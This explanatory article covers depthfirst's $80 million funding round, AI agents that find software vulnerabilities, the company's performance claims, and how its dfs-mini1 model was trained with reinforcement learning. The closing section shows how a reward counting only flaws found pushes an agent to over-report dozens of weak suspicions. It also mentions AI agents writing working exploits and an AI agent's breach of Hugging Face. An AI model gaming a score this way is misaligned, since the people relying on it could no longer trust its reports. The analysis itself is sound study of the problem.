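# depthfirst's $80 million Series B and the business of finding software flaws with AI

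## What was announced, and how software flaws are found

depthfirst is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents that find and fix security flaws in software. On 31 March 2026 it announced that it had raised $80 million from venture investors in its Series B, or second large sale of shares. depthfirst (2026) said it had now raised $120 million in total and would spend the new money on more security models, a larger research team and sales to more big companies. It released dfs-mini1, its first in-house model, the same day.

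### A flaw and its life

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. Suppose a shop's website shows a customer her invoice at an address that ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and sees somebody else's invoice. The site checked that she had logged in, but not that the invoice was hers. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives nearly the same example, in which a developer gives each user a menu of her own invoices but forgets that an attacker can skip the menu and send any invoice number.

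Security engineers call this family of flaws broken access control. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2025 at OpenReview, the site where many machine-learning conferences run their peer review. Such a flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

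A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds before the software's maintainers know about it. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the fairly standard procedure that follows if the finder is honest. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor. The vendor confirms it, writes a patch and gives a release date, and the finder agrees to keep the flaw secret until then. The finder may test the patch, and the two sides exchange drafts of what they will publish. The patch and the public warnings come out together on the agreed day. Sometimes the vendor does not answer, or disputes that the flaw matters, and some finders then publish alone.

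Soon after publication, the flaw gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue holds one record per flaw, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products. The catalogue is growing fast. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports a record 48,185 CVEs for 2025, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a forecast of roughly 66,000 for 2026, partly because of AI-assisted discovery.

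A shop can fix a flaw in its own website by changing the code on its server. When the flaw is in software that other people install, each of them has to install the patch too, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations in Verizon's yearly breach study took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. Those figures cover the year to October 2025, so the backlog was already too long before the surge in AI-assisted discovery began adding to it.

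### Rules, random input and human readers

Static analysis uses fixed rules to search code for flaws without running it. It works well when a flaw follows a recognisable pattern. In SQL injection, for example, a website pastes whatever a visitor types in a search box straight into a database command, so the visitor can type a command of her own. A rule for this flaw lists the functions that read a visitor's input and the functions that must never receive that input raw. The tool then traces whether data gets from the first group to the second. A rule written once for a language works for every program in that language.

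Such a rule would find nothing to match in the invoice page's code, which takes a number and fetches the invoice with that number. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. It is wrong here because each invoice in this business belongs to one account, and whoever wrote the rule could not have known that. Programmers call this a business logic error. The fix is to add one condition to the database query so that it fetches the invoice only if it belongs to this customer.

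Duarte and colleagues tested the point on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. Two widely used static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them, although Semgrep alone produced 6,398 reports on the same code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes the same divide in a different kind of software, where rules did well on bugs with a fixed signature in the code and badly on bugs that depended on who should have access. MITRE, by contrast, rates static analysis as highly effective against the invoice flaw, though it acknowledges in the same entry that the method finds only "some instances". The failure to find any of the 30 flaws is hard to reconcile with that rating, but the sample is small and may be biased against the analysers, because flaws that a project's own scanner catches early are never published.

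Fuzzing takes the opposite approach and runs the program. A fuzzer feeds it random or mutated input, thousands of times a second, until something crashes. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzing is very good at finding memory-handling errors, where a crash proves that something is wrong. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, has helped fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

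Many flaws survive fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a researcher who found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework for Linux, after it had been fuzzed continuously for seven years. The fuzzers had been reaching only about 19% of its code. Fuzzers can also miss flaws in code they do reach. In one teaching example, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without discovering that it fails whenever a certain field equals 4,312. Some flaws need an input of more than two gigabytes, and one needed twelve hours of running time, while a fuzzer typically allows each attempt a few milliseconds. Fuzzing misses the invoice flaw because a server that sends out the wrong customer's invoice does not crash.

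That leaves human audit. An engineer who reads the code behind the invoice page, and knows what an invoice is, will probably spot the missing condition at once. But reading all the code takes a long time. The applications that Duarte and colleagues collected had a median of 220 routes (a route is an address pattern together with the code that answers it) and 151,000 lines of server code. At 15 minutes per route, an audit would take 55 hours, and the code may change again the next week. Testers can also log in under two accounts and compare what each one sees, but this checks only the pages they try.

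### What an agent does differently

A language model can read code somewhat like that engineer does. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools such as file search and a command line. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, instructions and context and checks the output.

To examine the invoice page, an agent would open the code that handles the request and follow it to the definition of an invoice, which shows that every invoice has an owner. It would notice that the query ignores the owner, then look for a check elsewhere in the application that makes up for this. If it found none, it could test for the flaw by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice.

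An agent working without a set procedure misses most flaws. Duarte and colleagues told one to audit each application and allowed it 200 steps. It used 59 on average, usually declared itself finished, and found 3 of the 30 flaws. They then put the same model into a harness that lists every route in the application and gives the agent one at a time. For each route, the agent must write down what the code should guarantee, find the lines that enforce it, and try to describe a request that would break it. This version found 19 of the 30 flaws. Most of those it missed were on routes it had read but misjudged. Its results also varied between runs. On eight of the smaller cases, it found an average of 68% of the flaws per run, while five runs together found 75%.

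The ABSENTIA harness only reads code, while *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) also tests whether the suspected flaws can be exploited. Its system started with 64,132 functions in eight open-source projects and used ordinary program analysis to discard those an outsider could not reach, which left 2,281. Models flagged 376 pieces of the remaining code as suspect. A model acting as a remote attacker with no special privileges then tried to work out an attack on each, which narrowed the list to 190. Finally, a model wrote an attack for each of the 190 and ran it in a sealed-off container, where 144 succeeded. The total cost was $1,461, or about $10 per working attack. Because a model also built the test environments, a successful attack is good evidence of a flaw but weaker than confirmation by the project's maintainers.

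Agents can mistake code that resembles a security check for one that works. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a business-intelligence platform. Before deleting an access token, the code checks with a permission library that the user is allowed to delete it. But the token description it passes to the library is filled in with the user's own details, so the check always passes, and any user who learns the identifier of another person's token can delete it. The model used in the paper missed this flaw. In the paper's proposed method, the model can flag any suspected flaw, but only conventional program analysis can dismiss one. On 69 pairs of flawed and repaired code, this method caught 85.2% of the flawed versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone. It also found 112 zero-days in live open-source projects.

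### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well any of these tools works. Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities in a piece of code that the tool finds. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are real vulnerabilities. Take a program with 10 real flaws and two imaginary tools:

| | Reports | Reports that are real | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 40 | 8 | 8 of 10 = 80% | 8 of 40 = 20% |
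| Tool B | 5 | 4 | 4 of 10 = 40% | 4 of 5 = 80% |

Tool A finds twice as many flaws, but many developers would still prefer Tool B, because somebody has to check all 40 of Tool A's reports and 32 of them are false alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, measured this problem at the Chinese company Tencent. Of 433 alarms from its in-house static analyser, 328 were false, which is a precision of 24%, and each alarm took a developer 10 to 20 minutes to check. At that rate, checking Tool A's false alarms would take between five and eleven hours.

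Besides wasting time, frequent false alarms lead developers to stop reading the reports carefully and miss real flaws, *QASecClaw* (2026) warns. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that false alarms were the most common complaint about static analysis, appearing in over two-thirds of the papers. Developers at Microsoft told researchers that they would accept some missed flaws in return for far fewer false alarms, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026).

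AI tools face the same trade-off. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (September 2025) reported that Anthropic's coding agent had found 46 real vulnerabilities in popular Python applications, with 14% precision. By August 2026 the pattern had reversed, at least on flaws of the invoice type. Semgrep (2026) measured 80.1% precision but only 13.9% recall for Anthropic's Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Semgrep's own product, which combines rules with a model, had 57.5% precision and 59.9% recall. Semgrep ran that test and sells one of the products tested, so the ranking needs independent support.

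Recall is also harder to measure, because it requires knowing every real flaw in the code, and nobody knows that for real software. Testers instead use lists of flaws that people have already found. In its announcement, depthfirst says its platform has "many orders of magnitude higher recall" than other approaches, but gives no figures. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so an advantage of even two orders of magnitude would mean that the other approaches find 1% of flaws or less. That is possible for rule-based tools on invoice-type flaws, but hard to believe of security tools in general.

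### Training a model for the job

The ABSENTIA harness raised the number of flaws a model found from 3 to 19 without changing the model. A company can also change the model itself, as depthfirst did with dfs-mini1. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numerical weights, which its developer first sets by training it on an enormous body of text and code. Few companies can afford that stage. Post-training, which trains an existing model further to make it better at chosen tasks, costs far less. depthfirst post-trained an open-source model by reinforcement learning on security tasks.

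In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that the steps in higher-scoring attempts become more likely. The task might use a piece of code with a known flaw, and the score might depend on whether the model's report names that flaw or its attack works. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning in advance, but someone has to devise a score that a program can compute reliably, and the model will learn whatever that score rewards. If it rewards only the flaws found, the best strategy is to report everything, and training produces a more extreme version of Tool A. The score therefore has to include a penalty for false alarms, and the size of that penalty helps determine the finished model's balance between recall and precision.

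## The company, its product and its two funding rounds, October 2024 to March 2026

Andrea Michi, depthfirst's chief technology officer, worked on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind before he co-founded the company. According to depthfirst's company page, his projects there included the Gemini models and AlphaDev, a system that searched for faster ways to sort data. Sorting suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether each attempt sorts correctly and measure how fast it runs. Attacks on software are similar, since a program can often check whether one worked.

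His co-founders had more experience running and protecting large systems. Qasim Mithani, the chief executive, built developer and security products in the early days of Amazon's cloud business, then infrastructure at Databricks, which sells data-processing software. Daniele Perito, a former security researcher at UC Berkeley, led security and fraud prevention at the payments app Cash App and co-founded Faire, an online wholesale marketplace. *AI security firm, depthfirst, announces $40 million series A* (Ropek, 2026) dates the founding to October 2024.

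depthfirst also had a fourth co-founder, Jeeyoung Kim. In May 2025 its team page listed Kim as chief technology officer and Michi as chief AI officer. By September the page no longer listed Kim, and Michi was chief technology officer. The September page also listed six early employees, three of them from Databricks. Only one, Mav Levin, had the title of security researcher. He came from Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit.

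### What General Security Intelligence does with a customer's code

The company sells a platform named General Security Intelligence. It had been on sale for four months by mid-January 2026, according to CIO Influence's *depthfirst Announces $40M Series A to Secure the World’s Software*, a copy of the company's funding release. A customer first connects the repositories that hold its code. depthfirst's product page describes the next steps, which the invoice flaw from the previous section can illustrate.

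To map a customer's code, the platform first has several language models read each repository in parallel for hours and record how data moves, which services call each other and which outside libraries the code uses. The customer can add context in plain language, such as what a service does and who uses it, and can write detection rules in English. A shop might write that only the account that owns an invoice may see it, a fact about the business that conventional static analysis lacked.

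Agents then search the mapped paths for flaws. Some attacks combine two flaws. If the shop's invoice numbers were too long and random to guess, the missing ownership check would be hard to exploit unless a second flaw elsewhere on the site revealed other customers' numbers. A tool that examines one file at a time would probably rate both flaws as minor.

When the platform finds a possible flaw, it works out what an attacker would need and tries the attack on the running application. It reports only the flaws it can trigger to the customer's developers. This step matters because it is hard to tell from code alone whether an attack would work in practice. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises that objection to a rival product, Anthropic's Claude Code Security. The paper points out that many breaches come from how a company has configured its systems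 or set up its logins, which the source code does not show.

The test raises precision, but it can lower recall, because developers never hear about a real flaw if the agent fails to build a working attack for it. In the OpenAnt experiment, 46 of the 190 suspected flaws that reached the final stage did not yield a working attack, and some of those may have been real. depthfirst does not report how much its own filter discards.

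For each confirmed flaw, the platform writes a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer can merge (accept) or reject. In the invoice case, it would add the missing condition to the database query. After the merge, the platform repeats the original attack and closes the finding only if the attack now fails. This test catches a patch that does not work but may miss one that is too narrow. If the shop also offers invoices as PDF downloads through separate code, for example, the repeated attack on the web page could fail while the downloads were still vulnerable.

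The platform uses developers' responses to adjust its later recommendations, and customers can see the adjustments. This suggests that it stores most of what it learns as readable notes or settings, since people can't read changes to a model's weights. The feedback should reduce repeated false alarms, but a developer who wrongly dismisses a real flaw may cause the platform to stop reporting similar ones.

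The product page lists several related services. One looks for passwords and access keys left in code, and another checks whether a customer's program ever runs the vulnerable part of a library it includes. The newest, Dependency Firewall, blocks malicious open-source packages before anyone at the customer's company can install them. depthfirst launched it on 1 June 2026, according to *DepthFirst*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify.

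### Customers and performance claims

In January depthfirst named four customers: AngelList, which runs a platform for startup investing; Moveworks, which makes an AI assistant for office workers; Lovable, whose users build apps by describing them; and Supabase, which hosts databases. The March announcement also named the project-management company ClickUp and incident.io, whose software helps engineers handle outages. depthfirst also said it worked with Fortune 500 companies but did not name any. Simplify also names Persona, an identity-checking company, and its summary of a Forbes report gives a total of over 20 customers in March.

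Two customers praised the product in the January release. Alberto Martinez, AngelList's head of security, said it had doubled the efficiency of his security-engineering team. Damian Hasse, who runs security at Moveworks, said it had found backdoors and malware as well as ordinary defects. A company picks its own testimonials, and neither man said how many flaws the product had found or how many hours it had saved.

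In its March announcement, depthfirst made two performance claims about the platform. One was a recall advantage of "many orders of magnitude", which is doubtful because recall cannot exceed 100%. The claim also conflicts with the company's own January figures, which said its agents found eight times as many real vulnerabilities as traditional static analysis, with 85% fewer false positives. If both tools scanned the same code, they had the same real flaws to find, so finding eight times as many means eight times the recall, which is less than one order of magnitude.

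An example shows how good the January figures would be if they held up. Take a program with 10 real flaws, and a static analyser that finds one of them and raises 20 false alarms. With depthfirst's ratios, its agents would find eight flaws and raise three false alarms:

| | Real flaws found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 1 of 10 | 20 | 10% | 5% |
| depthfirst, at its January ratios | 8 of 10 | 3 | 80% | 73% |

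Most security teams would be delighted with that improvement, but it falls short of two orders of magnitude even on the most favourable measure, real flaws per false alarm, which rises about 53-fold. The release did not name the static analysers or the code used in the comparison, or give the number of flaws, and all three can greatly affect the result. The March wording is more likely just marketing, though it may come from a test like ABSENTIA's, where the static analysers found nothing and a single find would have been an infinite improvement.

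The other claim is that developers accept and merge 80% of the fixes the platform recommends. This number is more useful because customers' own engineers make the decision. It is closest to a measure of precision, since few developers will knowingly change working code to fix an imaginary flaw. But it can overstate precision, because developers may merge an unnecessary check that is harmless and quicker to accept than to argue about. It can also understate precision, because developers may reject the proposed fix for a real flaw and write their own.

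The merge rate does not measure missed flaws. If a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and the platform finds five, proposes a fix for each, and developers merge four, the merge rate is 80% but recall, the share of vulnerabilities found, is 0.5%. A tool can also raise its merge rate by proposing only its highest-confidence fixes, but this lowers recall. It is unclear whether the reported 80% includes recommendations that nobody has reviewed yet, or what period it covers.

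In January depthfirst also reported a state-of-the-art result on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. It claimed a 90% improvement over its earlier results but did not give a score, so the rise could have been from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. In the release, depthfirst attributed the result to "the company's model", but it introduced dfs-mini1 in March as its first in-house security model. The January result therefore probably came from its harness running on another developer's model.

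### The two rounds

Both rounds came within three months of the company's emergence from stealth, the period in which a startup avoids publicity.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Amount | $40 million | $80 million |
| Lead investor | Accel | Meritech Capital |
| Other funds | Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Mantis VC, SV Angel | Forerunner Ventures and The House Fund (both new); Accel, Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Mantis VC |
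| Named individuals | Jeff Dean, Kirsten Green, Colin Evans, Logan Kilpatrick, Julian Schrittwieser | None |
| Stated uses | Research and development, sales and marketing, hiring | More security models in new domains, a larger AI research team, sales to large companies |

Simplify lists the Business Wire copy of the second release under 1 April, which may be why some coverage places the round in April. Fenwick, depthfirst's law firm for the Series B, gives the same investors and uses for the money. SV Angel is the only fund from the first round that does not appear in the second.

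Kirsten Green, the founder of Forerunner Ventures, invested personally in January, before her firm did in March. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, is the best-known investor on the list. He also invested in RunSybil, whose agents attack customers' software to find its weaknesses. RunSybil announced $40 million in funding on 18 March (Goldman, 2026). Dean's investments therefore suggest an interest in this kind of company more than a preference for depthfirst.

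depthfirst announced the two rounds 76 days apart, and they add up to the $120 million it gives as its total funding. That total does not include a separate seed round, the smaller investment that usually pays for a startup's first year or two. Yet depthfirst had at least eight people by May 2025, eight months before it announced the Series A, so it must have had an earlier source of money. The $40 million Series A may have included that earlier money, or the company may have left a small first round out of its total. Simplify's profile of depthfirst lists three rounds totalling $140.8 million, which would fit an earlier round of about $21 million, but it does not itemise the sum and elsewhere gives the total as $120 million.

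depthfirst's release did not state a valuation or any revenue. Forbes supplied some of what was missing on the same day, according to Simplify's summary, which gives a valuation of $580 million and revenue growth of 300% over two quarters. If the $580 million includes the new money, the investors bought about 14% of the company. If it does not, they bought about 12%. Either way they valued depthfirst at up to $29 million for each of its 20 or more customers, so they were plainly paying for expected growth.

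The 300% increase means that revenue quadrupled, which is less impressive than it looks because the product had gone on sale only about two quarters earlier. Almost any company with a few early customers can quadruple its revenue from such a small base. Without a dollar figure, it is impossible to tell whether revenue was closer to $1 million or $20 million.

No later round had appeared by November 2026, when Simplify still listed Series B as the company's latest stage. depthfirst's press releases in May and June also repeated the $120 million total. The company's job listings in November give a rough idea of where the money was going. Of 22 open roles, nine were in engineering, seven in sales and two in applied research, and two of the sales jobs were in Australia. The listings show that the company was putting a good deal of effort into selling, but they do not prove that research was a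 lower priority, since one advertisement can stand for several hires.

### The investors' argument

In making the case for the company, Mithani and his investors argued that AI writes code faster than people can check it, that attackers use AI too, that older security tools will be replaced, and that whoever replaces them must own both the product and the model inside it.

There is good evidence that faster software development increases the need for security. Mithani said in January that "software is written faster than it can be secured", and CSIS agrees that faster development gives attackers more targets. But the extra business may not go to a security company. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, argues in *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* that an agent that writes new code can also find, fix and test its own mistakes as it goes. If so, much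 of the benefit would go to the companies that sell coding agents. Forrester makes an exception for older software, where few companies have the knowledge or confidence to let an agent make large changes unsupervised. A specialist may find more business there.

Attackers' use of AI was already hard to dispute by the time of the Series B. Ropek cites Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that it had stopped what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Advisor Perspectives' *Artificial Intelligence Content Hub* repeats a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported an 89% yearly rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and part of the rise could come from established groups that began to use AI. Further evidence came in August 2026, when researchers at the Black Hat security conference analysed an AI agent's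 breach of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning*.

CSIS expects AI to speed up both attack and defence without giving either a decisive advantage. That would be bad for the public but quite good for a company that sells defence, because its customers would have to keep buying to stay as secure as they were.

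To support the claim that older tools will lose their place, Mithani said in the March release that "recent public-market reactions" suggested investors were starting to see that AI would disrupt established security products. He did not name the reactions, but there had been two obvious ones.

On 20 February Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Shares in JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages, fell about 25% that day. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike lost almost 8%. On the next trading day, 23 February, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each fell around 11%, according to CSIS, and a fund that tracks the sector fell to its lowest level since November 2023.

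The second fall came on 27 March, four days before depthfirst's announcement. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* traces it to a Fortune report on a leaked draft blog post about a model Anthropic was testing. CrowdStrike, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks lost around 6%, according to XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026). Mithani may have had both falls in mind, but February's fits his argument better because it followed the launch of a product that does much the same job as depthfirst's.

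Neither fall is good evidence that code-scanning companies were about to lose their customers, because most of the companies that lost value sell other products. CrowdStrike watches running computers for signs of an intruder, and Okta, which fell about 8% on 20 February, manages logins. Forrester attributes their losses to contagion, and CSIS calls the episode an overreaction. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the companies whose core business was exposed. All four were privately held, so neither fall included them.

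The share prices soon recovered. CrowdStrike rose 64% and Palo Alto Networks 57% in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026), and both reached record highs in August. By then analysts were arguing that fear of AI would make companies spend more on security. The summer's prices count against Mithani's view if February's counted for it, but both are weak evidence because the stocks mostly belong to companies that do not scan code.

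Forrester still thinks that rule-based scanners are in trouble, because a finance director who already pays for an AI coding agent will ask why the company also needs a six-figure contract for a separate scanner. This supports Mithani's third premise, but it is awkward for depthfirst, which also sells a separate product. Of the events covered here, a general AI lab's entry into depthfirst's own business best fits Mithani's remark about the market.

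His answer, the fourth premise, is that a winning company needs security-specific models inside products built for security work, and that few teams have the data, tests and post-training skill to make them. Michi added that a company that controls its own training can optimise for what matters in its field, which here means finding and verifying vulnerabilities. Sara Ittelson, a partner at Accel, praised depthfirst as a company that could "own both the product experience and the intelligence underneath it".

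The big labs also own both a model and a security product. Anthropic had Claude Code Security, OpenAI had a similar agent named Aardvark, and Google had CodeMender, which combines its Gemini models with conventional program analysis. Owning both therefore doesn't set depthfirst apart from them, so it has to be noticeably better or cheaper at finding software flaws. Forrester doubts that being better will be enough, because a lab's tool need only be adequate if it comes bundled with something the customer already buys. It also thinks Anthropic's main aim is to make customers trust the code that its coding agent writes. If so, Anthropic could afford to give the security tool away.

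Forrester expects specialised security companies to be acquired. A sale of depthfirst could still pay well for the investors who put in $120 million, if the price were high enough. Customers who want a supplier separate from the AI labs would have more reason to be concerned.

In March 2026 the fourth premise was also still mostly a plan. depthfirst described dfs-mini1 in its release as an open-source model with further training, although Simplify's summary of the Forbes report says the company was building models from scratch. The model initially focused on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. None of the five customers in the March announcement is mainly a smart-contract business, so depthfirst still had to show that a model trained on such contracts could help with the software they run. The company said early internal tests suggested it could,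 and called the evidence preliminary.

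## How the first model, dfs-mini1, was trained

depthfirst built dfs-mini1 on gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. The original training run took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), in *Antares*, put the rent of one such chip at $2 to $4 an hour, so repeating the run would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million, before any salaries or failed experiments. depthfirst got the result for nothing and paid only for the further training.

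The model also takes little compute to run, because it is a mixture of experts. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an ordinary model uses nearly all its weights on every token. In a mixture of experts, most of the weights are in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers has 128 experts, of which the router picks four for each token.

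The experts hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights. Each token uses four of the 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion weights, plus another 1.5 billion that are active for every token. The total is 5.1 billion, around 4% of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the active weights, but the memory has to hold all of them because the router may pick any expert next. OpenAI reduced the memory needed by storing the expert weights in compressed form, so the whole model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Low computation per token matters a lot for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats long tasks many times.

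Before releasing this model, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for hacking to test how capable an attacker could make it, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for "High" cyber capability. depthfirst had the narrower aim of finding flaws in smart contracts.

### The training tasks and the reward

The tasks came from past audits, in which reviewers had examined a smart contract's code and listed its flaws. For each task, depthfirst started a sandbox, an isolated environment that contained the code and a command line, and told the agent to find the vulnerabilities. The reviewers' list served as the answer key. depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes thousands of these sandboxes, with code in four programming languages from several auditing platforms. None of the audits appears in EVMbench, the OpenAI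 test that the company later used to evaluate the model. On average, the training audits had 50% more code in scope than those in EVMbench.

depthfirst describes the reward only as a continuous signal based on "overall detection coverage". The simplest formula that fits is:

*reward = known flaws the agent reported ÷ known flaws in the audit*

Suppose an audit lists five flaws and the agent makes four separate attempts at it. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts with each other. It gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. depthfirst does not name its algorithm, but GRPO shows how such a reward changes a model. Here the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14:

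| Attempt | Known flaws found | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +1.41 |

Training on this group makes everything the model wrote in attempt 4 slightly more likely, including its reasoning, commands and final report, and everything it wrote in attempt 1 slightly less likely. The two average attempts have no effect. If attempt 4 found its third flaw by opening a file that the others skipped, the model will open files like that more often. It also becomes more likely to repeat any useless commands in attempt 4, but such commands appear about as often in bad attempts as in good ones, so their effects mostly cancel over thousands of attempts.

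Without partial credit, all four attempts would have scored zero because none found all five flaws, and the model would have learned nothing from the audit. Large audits with many flaws would have been almost useless for training.

### Working in a 32,000-token window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. gpt-oss-120b can handle 131,072 tokens, but depthfirst limited it to 32,000 during training. An agent auditing a large program fills that window long before it has read all the code. To solve this, depthfirst used compaction, in which the model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. In an audit, the summary might list the files the model has read, two suspected flaws and the function it meant to check next.

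depthfirst cites two methods as its inspiration, ReSum and SUPO. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, worked with web-search agents, which also had a 32,000-token limit. When an agent nears the limit, a separate model condenses its history, and the agent restarts with only the original question and the summary. This creates a difficulty for training, because the reward arrives at the very end, perhaps several restarts after the step that earned it. Their answer is to cut the attempt into segments at each summary and give every segment the advantage of the whole attempt. If attempt 4 in the table had stopped for two summaries, each of its three segments would receive +1.41, even if the agent did nothing in the first one except rule out some files. On three search benchmarks, summarising improved the agents' results by 4.5% on average, and training them to work from summaries added another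 8.2%.

In ReSum, the agent learns to use summaries but not to write them. SUPO, from *Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has the agent write its own summaries and trains this skill along with everything else the agent does. Summaries that drop a promising lead tend to be followed by low scores, so training makes them rarer. As in SUPO, dfs-mini1 writes its own summaries as well as auditing the code. *CompactionRL* (2026) gives a good reason to train both together, reporting that changing only the model that writes the summaries greatly affected how often agents completed their tasks.

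Compaction can more than make up for a small window. In an experiment with the same 32,000-token limit, *ECHO* (2026) allowed agents up to five restarts, which let them work through as many as 192,000 tokens, more than gpt-oss-120b can hold in its full window.

As depthfirst trained dfs-mini1 for longer, the model took more turns per task, compacted its context more often and wrote shorter summaries. It compacted more often partly because the extra turns filled the context window more often. The shorter summaries are better evidence that the model had learned something. The reward as described includes no bonus for brevity, but a short summary leaves more room for code, and one that left out too much would make the agent miss flaws.

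depthfirst suggests that the small window may even have helped, because models reason less well as their input grows. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, describe the same problem in agents, whose reasoning gets worse as clutter from earlier steps builds up. But depthfirst did not report a comparison with a longer window, and the best limit may be higher. The developers of another model tried several thresholds for summarising and got the best results at 80,000 tokens, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). Their model and tasks were different, so 80,000 may not be right for code audits either. depthfirst calls the 32,000-token limit a "key constraint" of its setup, which sounds more like a matter of cost or hardware than a deliberate choice to improve the model's reasoning.

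### Why the agent had only a command line

Early versions of the agent used the command line to try to install Slither, a static analyser for smart contracts. depthfirst found that this consistently made the results worse. Slither's alarms were almost always false, and the agent fixated on them and neglected the rest of the code. The company therefore used training to discourage the agent from installing such tools.

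It is a little odd that depthfirst had to step in. If using Slither led the model to find fewer flaws, those attempts should have scored lower, and training should have removed the habit by itself. One possible explanation is that a half-trained agent does better with Slither's quick list of possible flaws than with its own poor reading of the code. Training would then reinforce the use of Slither before the model had learned anything better. depthfirst similarly worried that a tool with a fixed method would narrow the model's range of strategies too early, so it provided only a command line and left the agent to build its own searches.

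Vijay and colleagues at Cisco made the same choice and enforced it more strictly. They trained three small models, the largest with 3 billion weights, to find which files in a program contain a given type of vulnerability. The agents could read files through a terminal but had no network access and could not install anything. On a test of 500 tasks, the largest model had an F1 score of 0.223. (F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.) GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 0.221 at its default setting and 0.229 at its highest, and conventional static analysers scored below the Cisco models. All these scores are low, but a command line was evidently enough for a small model to score about as well as a frontier model.

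Static analysis can help an agent in another way. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the analyser CodeQL to map which functions in a program call which others, then passes the relevant code to its own model, which decides whether the code is vulnerable. CodeQL raises no alarms here, so the model has none to fixate on. depthfirst's experience with Slither is a good reason not to give an agent another tool's verdicts, but a weaker reason not to give it a map of the code.

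### How the reward led to over-reporting

The reward formula has no term for false alarms, so it favours an agent that behaves like Tool A in the first section. Take the audit with five known flaws again, and suppose the agent is sure of two and has 20 weaker suspicions. Each suspicion has a 5% chance of matching one of the other three flaws, so on average one of the 20 will be right (assuming that no two match the same flaw):

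| | Reports | Known flaws found, on average | Reward | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only what it is sure of | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Reports everything | 22 | 3 | 0.6 | 14% |

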